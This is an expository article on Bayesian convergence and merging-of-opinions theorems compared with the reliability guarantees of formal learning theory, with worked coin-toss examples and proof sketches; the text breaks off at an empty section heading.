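# Bayesian convergence theorems and the reliability guarantees of formal learning theory

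## What do the two kinds of guarantee promise?

Bayesian convergence theorems and formal learning theory both concern an inquirer who receives an endless sequence of observations and has a question that finitely many of them may never settle, such as whether every raven she will ever see is black. A Bayesian inquirer holds degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability. The convergence theorems show that, according to their own starting beliefs, such inquirers are certain to reach the truth in the long run and, under suitable conditions, to come to agree with one another. Formal learning theory does not rely on starting degrees of belief. It is the study of which procedures for turning data into answers eventually reach the truth on every sequence of data consistent with the inquirer's background knowledge.

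The Bayesian results go back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and to a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. In formal learning theory, Hilary Putnam developed an idea of his teacher Hans Reichenbach into a general framework for inductive inference in the 1960s. As Schulte recounts in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999), Putnam used it to argue that Rudolf Carnap's formulas for degrees of confirmation were a poor means of converging to the truth. E. Mark Gold arrived at the same conception independently in 1967, while studying how anyone could learn a language. Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly then brought it into the philosophy of science. The two camps have sometimes been at odds. In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Suppes (1998) called "extravagant" Kelly's thesis that computability should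 replace probability as the central concept of scientific method.

### Streams, hypotheses, priors and methods

Suppose that observations come in two kinds, coded 0 and 1. For a bird-watcher, 0 might stand for a black raven and 1 for a raven of any other colour. A data stream is an infinite sequence of these digits, and at stage n the inquirer has only the first n. A hypothesis is a claim whose truth depends only on the stream, so Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, identify it with the set of streams on which it is true. "All ravens are black" is the set whose only member is the endless stream of zeros, and "Some raven is not black" is the set of all other streams.

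A drawback of this treatment is that it narrows "all ravens" to "all ravens that the inquirer will observe". *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) considers the hypothesis without this restriction. If a demon always keeps one white raven out of the inquirer's sight, the data are exactly what they would be in a world with no white ravens, so any method that converges to the truth in one of these worlds must fail in the other. A Bayesian has the same problem, because the data never change her initial odds between the two worlds. The guarantees discussed here therefore concern only questions that the complete data stream would answer.

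A prior is the probability measure over data streams that a person holds before observing anything. The probabilities of all finite beginnings are enough to specify it. A fair coin, for instance, gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to every beginning of length n, and therefore probability zero to each individual stream, even though one of them must occur. The classical theorems also assume that the prior is countably additive, which means that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The person learns by conditioning, which means replacing each probability with the probability given everything observed so far. The resulting posterior probability of a hypothesis H given data e is the prior probability of H and e together, divided by the prior probability of e.

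A method is any function from finite sequences of data to verdicts. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) defines a verdict as either one of the hypotheses or "no guess yet", but he notes that degrees of belief would also fit the framework. So a Bayesian who conditions on a fixed prior is following one method among many. A simple way to compare her with someone who gives plain verdicts is to check whether her probability for the true hypothesis eventually stays above one half, a test Putnam applied to Carnap. The set K represents background knowledge and contains every data stream that could occur, given what the inquirer knows.

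### Almost every stream, or every stream

With these pieces in place, the two guarantees about a hypothesis H look like this.

- For a Bayesian with prior P: on all streams except a set to which P gives probability zero, the posterior for H goes to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.
- For a learning theorist with background knowledge K: on every stream in K, without exception, there is a stage after which the method's verdict on H is right and stays right.

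Probabilists shorten the Bayesian clause to "almost surely", which is harmless as long as one remembers whose probabilities are meant. A prior's failure set for a question is the set of streams on which the prior, updated by conditioning, does not reach the truth about that question. The theorem guarantees that this set has probability zero under the prior P itself, but a critic might doubt P. For example, someone who puts her whole prior on the fair coin gives "always zero" probability 0 at the start and ever after. That is the right answer on every stream except the one that is all zeros, which has probability zero under her prior, so the guarantee holds for her. If that stream occurs, she will still be certain after a million zeros that a 1 is coming.

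Lin describes a person whose prior gives probability zero to the world in which all ravens are black, and positive probability to a world that looks the same because a demon hides a nonblack raven. She can be certain that her posteriors will converge to the truth, yet she will never come to believe that all ravens are black, however many black ones she sees. Lin concludes that certainty of one's own convergence is too weak a standard to exclude priors that go against induction.

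The learning-theoretic guarantee depends on K instead. It doesn't apply if the actual stream lies outside K. K assigns no weights to its streams, so the method must succeed on every one, however strange. This standard is hard to meet, and for many hypotheses no method meets it, whereas the Bayesian statement holds for every hypothesis to which the prior assigns a probability at all.

### Which questions a method can settle

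How hard a question is depends on how its possible answers relate to finite pieces of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives the standard definitions, which are relative to background knowledge. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite run of observations entails it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, since observing one white raven is enough. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite run of observations contradicts it, as a white raven contradicts "all ravens are black". Schulte and Juhl connect these notions with topology. If two streams of observations count as close when they agree for a long time before differing, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of streams, and the refutable ones are exactly the closed sets.

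The limiting standards of success are weaker than verification and refutation, which end in certainty. A method decides a hypothesis in the limit if, on every allowed stream, it eventually gives the right answer and never changes it again, whether or not anyone could know that it has settled. Every refutable hypothesis is decidable in this sense, because a method can answer "true" until the data contradict the hypothesis and "false" from then on. Some hypotheses that are neither verifiable nor refutable are decidable too. One example from Schulte and Juhl is "there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe", assuming that an exhaustive search finds all that exist. The method answers "false" while the count is zero, "true" while it is between one and three, and "false" permanently once a fourth is found.

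Verification in the limit is an even weaker standard. The verdict must converge to "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true, but may keep changing forever when it is false. For example, a method can verify in the limit that only finitely many ones occur by answering "true" whenever the latest digit is 0 and "false" whenever it is 1. The verdict settles on "true" if the ones run out, and otherwise keeps returning to "false".

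No method can do better than that on this hypothesis if all binary streams are possible. Schulte and Juhl present it as the question whether there are finitely many kinds of elementary particle, with a 1 for each year that brings a new discovery, and they prove the impossibility with an imaginary demon who chooses the data:

1. The demon supplies ones until the method answers "infinitely many".
2. He then supplies zeros until it answers "finitely many".
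3. He goes back to ones, and so on without end.

If the method ever stops changing its answer, the demon keeps supplying the same digit forever, and by construction that digit makes the final answer false. If the method never stops changing its answer, it fails to settle. Either way, it fails on some stream, and the argument assumes only that the method works from finite data.

A question together with a set K of allowed streams is a solvable problem when some method identifies the correct answer in the limit on every stream in K. Suppose the question has finitely or countably many mutually exclusive answers that together cover every stream in K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is then solvable if and only if each answer is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. (Kelly's 1996 book has the proof.) "Finitely many ones" meets this condition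 because it is equivalent to "no ones, or at most one, or at most two", and so on, and observing one more 1 than a claim allows refutes that claim. But when every binary stream is possible, "infinitely many ones" cannot be written as such a disjunction, so the problem of deciding between the two answers is not solvable.

Shrinking K can make an unsolvable problem solvable. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If 1 stands for a black swan, the hypothesis that there are only finitely many ones is the same as before, but its denial is now "only finitely many swans are white", which is also a countable disjunction of refutable claims. The problem is therefore solvable, even though no finite sample contradicts either answer. For example, 100 white swans and 50 black ones are consistent with both. An inquirer who keeps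 a conjecture until the data contradict it would never give up a false one here. The encyclopedia's rule, which is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans so far are of the other colour, eventually settles on the true answer. This result depends on the ornithologist knowing that one of the two generalizations holds, and the theorem doesn't help in judging whether she does.

### One prior, two questions

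Now let all binary streams be possible again and ask whether the stream will consist of zeros for ever. A Bayesian puts probability 1/2 on the stream of zeros and 1/2 on a fair coin. The first possibility makes n zeros in a row certain, while the coin gives them probability 2⁻ⁿ. After n zeros her posterior for "always zero" is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

That is 0.667 after one zero, 0.970 after five and 0.999 after ten, approaching 1 without reaching it. If a 1 appears in the stream, the value drops to 0 and stays there. She therefore converges to the truth on every stream, so her failure set for this question is empty and her prior meets the learning theorist's standard as well as her own.

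The learning theorist can solve this problem without a prior, using the rule "answer 'always zero' until a 1 appears, then answer 'not always'". The rule is right in the limit on every stream and changes its answer at most once. A learner who instead answered "not always" after seeing only zeros would eventually have to switch to "always zero", in case the zeros never stopped. A 1 might then appear and force a second change.

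The same prior can be applied to a different question, whether only finitely many ones will occur. While the Bayesian sees only zeros, her posterior for "finitely many" follows the same formula as before. The first 1 rules out the stream of zeros and leaves only the coin. There are countably many streams with finitely many ones, and each has probability zero under the coin, so by countable additivity the whole set has probability zero. From then on she is certain that ones will keep occurring forever. On the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … she is certain of a falsehood at every stage, however many zeros follow. Her failure set now contains every stream that has at least one 1 but only finitely many. This set is infinite, but it has probability zero under her prior, so the Bayesian guarantee still holds.

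The method that goes by the latest digit is right in the limit on all of those streams. But on 0, 1, 0, 1, … it keeps changing its answer forever, while the Bayesian has the correct answer from the second digit on. A different prior could move her failures to other streams but could not eliminate them. If some prior failed on no stream, then answering "true" whenever its posterior exceeded one half would decide the question in the limit, which the demon argument shows is impossible.

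Even on the easy question, neither inquirer can tell when she has reached the truth. After ten zeros, the next digit could still be a one, which would overturn both the posterior of 0.999 and the verdict "always zero". Schulte borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The Bayesian also has a figure for the risk that she is wrong, here 1 in 1,025, but it depends on her prior. If she had started with a probability of one in a million on "always zero" and the rest on the coin, she would have needed twenty zeros to get past even odds.

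No one can fix a deadline in advance, either. Lin distinguishes uniform convergence, where a single sample size is enough for all allowed streams, from pointwise convergence, where each stream has its own. Only pointwise convergence is possible for "always zero". For any deadline n, the stream of zeros and a stream whose first 1 comes at n + 1 are identical through n, so a method gives the same verdict on both and is wrong about one of them.

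Schulte credits Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon with the old objection that a guarantee of this kind permits any behaviour in the short run. A reliable method stays reliable if its verdict on one finite sequence is changed to anything else. For example, a rule could put a coin's chance of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever happens, then follow the observed frequency, and it would have the same limit as a sensible rule. Learning theorists reply by adding further aims, chiefly to change one's mind as seldom as possible. Schulte applies this aim to a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle, in which either all emeralds are green or they are green up to some unknown point and blue afterwards. Any method that is sure to find the truth with at most one change of mind must answer "all green" or give no answer as long as it has seen only green emeralds. This restricts what the method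 may conjecture but not when it does so, and a method that gave no answer for the first thousand green emeralds would still comply.

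## When will two Bayesians who see the same data come to agree?

A Bayesian may start from almost any prior, and critics object that this makes scientific conclusions a matter of personal taste. The usual reply is that people who keep conditioning on the same data end up with nearly the same opinions. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage gave this convergence in 1963 as one reason why people call empirical research objective. Blackwell and Dubins had proved the main theorem behind the reply in 1962. It guarantees agreement only between people whose priors already resemble each other in a particular way, and much of the later work concerns how strong that assumption is.

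### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Petra and Quentin watch the same data stream, with priors P and Q. After n observations, each has a conditional probability for every claim about the rest of the stream, including claims about the next digit and claims about the infinite future, such as "the proportion of ones will approach 0.6". The total variation distance between their opinions at that point, dₙ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one claim. It is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something to which the other gives probability zero. Petra and Quentin merge if dₙ goes to 0 as n grows.

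The condition on the priors concerns events of probability zero. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Quentin then gives probability zero to everything to which Petra does, and perhaps to more besides. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, gives the theorem in this form:

- If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to 0 on all data streams except a set to which Q gives probability zero.

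So Quentin is certain that their opinions will merge. Petra may not be, because she may give some probability to streams that he has excluded, and the theorem does not guarantee merging on those streams. Both are certain of merging if each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

The proof compares the two priors stream by stream. Under the theorem's condition, there is a function Z on data streams, the density of Q with respect to P, that converts Petra's probabilities into Quentin's. He gets his probability for an event by adding up Z over the streams in it, weighted by her probabilities. Roughly, Z is 3 where he gives a stream three times the weight she does. The first n digits don't determine the whole stream, so let Zₙ be Petra's expectation of Z given those digits. Zₙ equals the likelihood ratio, Quentin's prior probability for the observed digits divided by hers.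 The argument then has four steps.

1. The sequence Z₁, Z₂, … is a martingale under P, which means that Petra's expectation of the next value always equals the present value. Standard theorems on martingales show that Zₙ converges to Z on all streams except a set of probability zero under P. By absolute continuity, that set has probability zero for Quentin too.
2. Once both have conditioned on n digits, the density of his opinions with respect to hers is Z/Zₙ. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which such a density differs from 1. So dₙ is Petra's conditional expectation of |Z − Zₙ|, divided by 2Zₙ.
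3. The divisor does not shrink to nothing. Quentin gives probability zero to the set of streams on which Z is 0, so he is certain that Zₙ has a positive limit.
4. The conditional expectation of |Z − Zₙ| goes to 0. This needs some care, since Z may be enormous on a few streams. The proof caps Z at a large number M, shows that the error in the capped part vanishes, and then lets M grow until nothing remains of the rest.

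It follows that dₙ goes to 0. The argument relies on countable additivity and absolute continuity. Without absolute continuity, Quentin would give positive probability to some set of streams to which Petra gives zero, and no density could turn her probabilities into his, since any multiple of zero is zero.

### Three pairs of opinions about a coin

Suppose both people believe that the stream comes from tossing a coin of unknown bias, with 1 for heads. Petra's prior for the bias is uniform, or Beta(1,1). Quentin's is Beta(2,5), which favours tails. After k heads in n tosses, someone with a Beta(a,b) prior assigns probability (a + k)/(a + b + n) to heads on the next toss. Petra therefore starts at 0.5 and Quentin at 2/7, or 0.286. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, her probability is 71/102, or 0.696, and his is 72/107, or 0.673. Both priors have positive density at every bias between 0 and 1, so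 they give probability zero to the same events, and both people are certain that their probabilities will merge.

Agreement about the whole future comes more slowly than agreement about the next toss. In this model, as QuantEcon shows, dₙ equals the total variation distance between the two posteriors for the bias. For Petra and Quentin, this distance starts at 0.41. After the 100 tosses it is still about 0.20 (using normal approximations to the posteriors), although their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.02. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the distance is about 0.02.

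Bayesians whose priors are further apart take longer to agree. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, who start at a distance of 0.99 from each other. Over 80 streams of coin tosses, with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average distance between them was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins with a bias below 0.004, a range to which the optimist's prior gave very little weight. The theorem doesn't limit how long agreement can take, so these results are consistent with it.

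If an actual coin's bias is exactly 0.65, the proportion of heads will almost surely approach 0.65, an event to which every Beta prior gives probability zero. The stream of tosses therefore belongs to the set of exceptions that the theorem allows. The opinions of two people with Beta priors still merge on such a stream, but the proof comes from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same normal curve.

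Now suppose Petra is certain that the bias is 0.5 and Quentin is certain that it is 0.6. Both believe that the tosses are independent, so neither changes a forecast in response to the data, and their forecasts stay 0.1 apart on every toss. They disagree as much as possible about the whole infinite sequence, because he is certain that the proportion of heads will approach 0.6 and she gives this probability zero. No finite run of tosses can bring them together, because both consider every finite run possible, so none can rule out what either of them believes about the bias.

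Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use a disagreement of this kind to prove the whole theorem more intuitively. Suppose Petra pays Quentin $9 when the coin lands heads, and he pays her $11 when it lands tails. He expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1 on each toss, and she expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of averaging a $1 gain per toss in the long run. The event that Quentin averages a $1 gain per toss therefore has probability 1 for him and 0 for her, which violates absolute continuity.

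Miller and Sanchirico show that two people who keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount can always arrange a series of bets that both expect to win, with limited stakes and each bet settled before the next begins. So if their disagreement never fades, there is an event that one of them considers possible and the other gives probability zero.

In the remaining pair, Petra again has the uniform prior, while Quentin is certain that the coin is fair. If it is fair, their forecasts for the next toss converge. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, for example, hers is 0.505 and his is 0.5. Yet their opinions never merge. Quentin is certain that the proportion of heads will approach exactly 0.5. Petra gives that limit probability zero, as she does every single value, and conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero. So dₙ is 1 at every stage, even though their forecasts for the next ten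 tosses eventually become nearly identical.

Whether two people merge depends on how fast their forecasts for the next digit approach each other. If both priors give every finite run of digits a positive probability, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when Quentin is certain that the squared Hellinger distances between their successive forecasts have a finite sum. This is a theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev, cited in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026). For forecasts near one half, the Hellinger distance is roughly proportional to the gap between them. With the uniform prior and the fair coin, the squared gap after n tosses is typically about 1/(4n), and the sum grows without limit. The same arithmetic applies to people who never learn. If Petra's forecast for toss m is always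 0.5, they merge when Quentin's is 0.5 + 0.1/m but not when it is 0.5 + 0.1/√m, even though the gap shrinks to zero in both cases.

### Agreement about the near future

In 1994, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave the name weak merging to the kind of agreement that the uniform prior reaches with the fair coin. It requires only that predictions about the next observation, or the next few, converge. Like merging, it depends on whose probabilities one uses. Quentin is certain that he and Petra will merge weakly, but Petra is certain that they won't. She expects the proportion of heads to approach some value other than one half, and her forecasts to approach that value while his stay at one half.

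Weak merging can occur without absolute continuity, as in the coin example. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a slightly weaker relation, almost weak merging, which allows short-range predictions to differ at some stages as long as the fraction of such stages tends to zero. One sufficient condition is that a person's prior is "diffused around" the true measure, roughly as the uniform prior surrounds the fair coin while giving it zero probability.

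Economists cared about this because of repeated games, in which the same players meet over and over and the history of their moves is a data stream. Each player has a prior about how the others will play, conditions on what she sees, and chooses her best response. Kalai and Lehrer argued in 1993 that such players learn to play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only her own. Let Q be the probability measure that the players' actual strategies generate over histories. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's prior, then each player's forecasts merge with Q, and everyone eventually responds almost optimally to what the others are actually doing. Weak merging would be nearly as useful to a player who cares mainly about payoffs in the next few rounds.

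Miller and Sanchirico accept the mathematics but doubt that players would satisfy the absolute continuity condition. With finitely or countably many possible histories, a player could satisfy it by giving every history positive probability, and refusing to do so would be dogmatic. But a game that never ends has uncountably many histories, and no prior can give all of them positive probability. For example, the measure that treats every binary digit as a fair coin toss spreads probability evenly over any fixed number of digits, and every other measure over those digits is absolutely continuous with respect to it. But a player who adopts it has a very strong opinion about infinite streams, because it gives probability 1 to the proportion of 1s converging to exactly one half.

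They also describe a prior as a tree with a forecast at every branching point, one for each finite history. Someone who filled in two such trees at random would have no reason to expect the forecasts far along a branch to match. Conditioning doesn't make them match, because it amounts to looking up the forecast at the point the data have reached. On this view, long-run agreement has to come from a similarity built into the trees at the start.

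Kalai and Lehrer had defended their condition by appeal to a stronger one, the "grain of truth", under which each player's prior gives positive weight to the true measure itself. Petra could add such a grain by putting 1% of her prior on an exactly fair coin and leaving 99% on the uniform prior. If the coin is fair, she will now merge with Quentin, but slowly. After 10,000 tosses with exactly half heads, her probability for the fair coin is about 0.45, and the distance between her and Quentin is still 0.55.

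Miller and Sanchirico object that Petra can give a grain of this kind to only countably many of the uncountably many measures that might be true. To include the right one, she must know a great deal before the first observation. Assuming that all players choose from one countable list of strategies does not help. Someone would have to explain how they came to share the list, and John Nachbar showed that a best response to beliefs about strategies on such a list may not be on it. Miller and Sanchirico do accept absolute continuity where everyone knows the general form of the process, as with independent tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. This covers much of ordinary statistics but is less useful in game theory, because opponents who are themselves learning do not behave like independent coin tosses.

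### Consensus or polarization

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for guaranteed merging. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart extend that result and examine what happens when absolute continuity fails. They then assume only the weaker condition that Quentin gives positive probability to any finite run of data to which Petra does, so that he can condition on whatever she learns.

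Any prior P divides into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that puts all its weight on an event to which Q gives probability zero. Let δ be the share of P in the first part. Nielsen and Stewart's "Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law" is as follows.

- Under P, the probability that dₙ goes to 0 is δ, and the probability that dₙ goes to 1 is 1 − δ.

If Petra is coherent, she must therefore be certain that she and Quentin will end up either in full agreement or as far apart as possible. She gives probability zero to their settling at a distance of 0.6, or to the distance fluctuating forever. The proof treats the two parts of her prior separately. If the actual stream comes from the first part, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies. If it comes from the second, some event has probability 1 under that part and 0 under Quentin's prior, and no amount of conditioning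 will change either value.

Suppose Quentin is certain that the coin is fair, while Petra puts half her prior on a fair coin and spreads the other half uniformly over all possible biases. Here δ is 1/2, and so is the initial distance. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Petra's probability that the coin is fair rises to 0.89 and the distance falls to 0.11. If 70 of the 100 tosses land heads instead, her probability falls to 0.002 and the distance rises to 0.998. Quentin was certain at the outset that they would merge, while Petra gave it even odds.

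Petra responds to 70 heads as most people would want her to, and the distance between her and Quentin grows because he can't respond at all. "Polarization" is therefore a misleading word here, since it suggests that both sides have dug in. Still, Quentin breaks no rule of Bayesian reasoning, because he has a coherent prior and conditions on the evidence. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, these two requirements do not rule out lasting disagreement.

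In the short run, shared evidence can increase disagreement between two people even when neither is dogmatic. Nielsen and Stewart adapt an example in which one person gives a claim G probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Both are about to see the toss of a fair coin unrelated to G. Consider the claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, both people give this claim probability 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the claim becomes equivalent to G, and their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9. They already disagreed about G, and later evidence about G might remove that disagreement. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows this, because it does not require dₙ to fall at every step. In a QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, one observation raises Quentin's expectation of the distance from 0.200 to 0.233, and a second observation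 then reduces the distance to zero.

### Discrediting a forecaster

Absolute continuity can also fail over a tiny disagreement. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, imagines two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. The first forecaster gives one of these events a probability of one in a million and the other zero, and the second does the reverse. Neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. But by Nielsen and Stewart's law, each forecaster should still give merging a probability of 0.999999, as long as both consider the same finite runs of data possible.

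Vovk does without a prior over data streams. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future, which they need not derive by conditioning. A sceptic starts with one unit of money in each of two accounts and uses each account to bet against one forecaster, at the prices implied by that forecaster's own forecasts. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy for which either the two forecasts converge in total variation or his capital grows without limit in at least one account, which discredits the forecaster he bets against from that account. The proof assumes finitely many possible observations at each step and forecasts that give every finite sequence a positive probability.

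A simplified version of the strategy shows how this works for the people who are certain of biases 0.5 and 0.6. Let p and q be the probabilities that Petra and Quentin gave to the side that came up on a given toss. The sceptic bets so that each toss multiplies his account with Petra by √(q/p)/0.9949 and his account with Quentin by √(p/q)/0.9949. The person who accepts each bet considers it fair. The square roots cancel when the two factors are multiplied, so the product of the two accounts grows by about 1% on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. After 1,000 tosses the product exceeds 25,000, so at least one account must hold about 160 units or more.

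This guarantee holds for every stream, so it is similar in form to the guarantees of formal learning theory. But it allows the sceptic to discredit both forecasters, and their forecasts to converge on something false. Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that his theorem, like the original, describes only the limit. More precise results exist for one-step-ahead forecasts.

### Groups of priors and uncertain evidence

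Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers two people. In 1990, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended it to certain sets of priors, which can represent the many members of a scientific community. Stewart and Nielsen explain the extension in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. It covers the set of all weighted averages of finitely many priors, provided each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to all the others. Almost surely, the members of this set merge uniformly, which means that the largest distance between any two of them goes to 0 as data accumulate. Conditioning a weighted average of the priors gives a weighted average of their posteriors, so no two members can end up further apart than the two most distant of those posteriors. For instance, after 70 heads in 100 tosses, every average of the Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,5) priors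 gives the next toss a probability of heads between 0.673 and 0.696.

The set of priors can also represent one person who has no precise probabilities. Someone whose opinion about a claim spans 0.1 to 0.9 may expect the data to narrow it towards a single value. The restriction to finitely many original priors is hard to remove. Schervish and Seidenfeld found that the members of some larger sets, even compact ones, may fail to merge uniformly, although weaker kinds of agreement still hold.

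Standard conditioning is also limited to data that people learn with certainty. Suppose a bird-watcher glimpses a raven at dusk and is 80% confident that it was black. Richard Jeffrey proposed that her new probability for any claim should be 0.8 times its probability given that the raven was black, plus 0.2 times its probability given that it was not. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, asked whether people's opinions still merge when they learn this way. They do if the evidence is "uncertain but solid", but generally not if it is "fluid".

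The theorem for solid evidence, as Stewart and Nielsen state it, requires each experience to give both people the same new probabilities for the evidence. Besides absolute continuity, it requires that small probabilities stay uniformly small as learning continues, and that people expect their future probabilities for the evidence to equal their present ones on average. Even then, they may converge on a shared probability such as 0.8 rather than on certainty. Stewart and Nielsen prove that the result also holds for the sets of priors that Schervish and Seidenfeld considered.

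With fluid evidence, the probability a person assigns to the evidence after an experience depends on what she believed before it. Suppose a glimpse of the raven multiplies everyone's odds for "black" by four. Someone who started at even odds moves to a probability of 0.8, and someone who started at odds of one to four moves to 0.5. Huttegger concludes that we should expect sustained rational disagreement in many such situations. This weakens the reply to the charge of subjectivity, because that reply assumed scientists could at least agree about what they had observed.

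### The streams on which forecasts come together

These theorems about priors show that the streams on which merging fails have probability zero, but they don't identify those streams. Huttegger and colleagues do so for a form of weak merging, when a computer could calculate the probabilities that each prior gives to finite runs of data. They use Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random stream. A test is a computable list of sets of streams, where the nth set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under Q, and a stream fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list. For a fair coin, one such test rules out all streams in which every second digit is 0. A stream is Martin-Löf random for Q if it fails no test. Claus-Peter Schnorr's weaker notion of randomness uses only tests in which the sets' exact probabilities are also computable.

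Huttegger and colleagues measure the gap between two forecasts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Quentin's expectation of the logarithm of the ratio of his probability for the next digit to Petra's. They prove that a stream is Martin-Löf random for Q exactly when, for every computable prior P close enough to Q, these divergences have a finite sum along the stream, which is a stronger condition than going to 0. P is close enough if Quentin's expectation of the same log ratio, computed from their prior probabilities for the first n digits, stays below some fixed bound for all n. If the smallest such bound must also be computable, the theorem characterizes Schnorr randomness instead. The uniform prior is not close enough to the fair coin, because the expectation grows roughly as half the logarithm of n. The Martin-Löf theorem also holds for forecasts of longer blocks of fixed length,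 but for such blocks they have proved only one direction of the Schnorr theorem.

The random streams for Q are those that obey every computably testable statistical law to which Quentin's prior gives probability one. He comes to agree with everyone sufficiently like him on exactly these streams. If the actual stream breaks one of those laws, he does not merge in this sense with some computable prior close to his.

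### What the agreement rests on

The theorem assumes that the priors are already similar in the required way. If rationality is to require absolute continuity, Nielsen and Stewart ask, with respect to which prior should everyone's opinions be absolutely continuous? When there are uncountably many possibilities, no single prior works for all the others. Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how much two people differ. It can hold when one person gives a claim probability 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but it fails when one gives it one in a million and the other gives it zero.

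John Earman has suggested that agreement about what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group of people a scientific community. Its members would then satisfy the theorem's condition by definition. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because it leaves open whether actual groups of researchers are communities in this sense. The condition is plausible when scientists share a statistical model and differ only about its parameters. The theorem is harder to apply when they disagree about which kind of model to use, and the charge of subjectivity is also strongest in those disputes.

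Even when two people's opinions merge, they may agree on something false. Suppose Petra and Quentin again have Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,5) priors, and the stream is 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating forever. After 10,000 digits, her probability that the next digit is 1 is 0.5000 and his is 0.4999. The distance between their opinions about the whole future is about 0.01. Both expect the stream to continue like tosses of a nearly fair coin, although anyone who noticed the alternation could predict every digit. Neither will ever learn the pattern, because both priors treat the order of the digits as irrelevant.

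## When is a Bayesian sure of reaching the truth, and what is that certainty worth?

Petra and Quentin each gave the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … probability zero, so each was certain at the start that it would not occur. Each was also certain of reaching the truth about every question that the complete stream would answer. The theorem behind this second certainty requires only one person with one prior.

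### Three versions of the theorem

Savage proved the simplest version in 1954, and Glymour (1980) sets it out in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. A person has a list of rival hypotheses about a repeatable experiment and is sure that one of them is true. She gives each a positive prior probability, and no two of them assign the outcomes the same chances. Before she begins, she can calculate the probability that her posterior for the true hypothesis will exceed a threshold such as 0.99 after n observations. As n grows, that probability approaches 1.

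Suppose a Bayesian knows that a coin favours one side by two to one, but not which side, and starts at even odds. Each head doubles her odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Her posterior for the truth exceeds 0.99 when the favoured side is at least seven tosses ahead. By her own calculation, the probability that it will exceed 0.99 is 0.48 after 20 tosses and 0.997 after 100.

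This result concerns one sample size at a time, so it doesn't rule out a posterior that falls back below 0.99 infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Savage noted that the strong law of large numbers would give a stronger result. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* points out that this extension needs assumptions that Savage's proof doesn't, including countable additivity.

Paul Lévy's zero-one law, from the 1930s, is far more general. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) starts from a version credited there to Joseph Doob. This version needs no repeatable experiment and no list of chances. For any countably additive prior and any hypothesis that the complete data stream settles, the posterior almost surely converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

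A person's best estimate of a quantity also converges almost surely to the true value, provided that the stream determines that value and the quantity has a finite expectation. One such quantity is the number of zeros before the first 1 in a series of fair tosses.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for sentences in 1982. Their language contains arithmetic and some empirical vocabulary, so it can express claims such as "after every 0 there is a later 1". The evidence is a list of sentences that must separate the possible worlds, meaning that for any two worlds, at least one sentence on the list is true in one and false in the other. The posterior probability of every sentence in the language then converges to its truth value, except on a set of worlds with prior probability zero.

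### Why the posterior settles down

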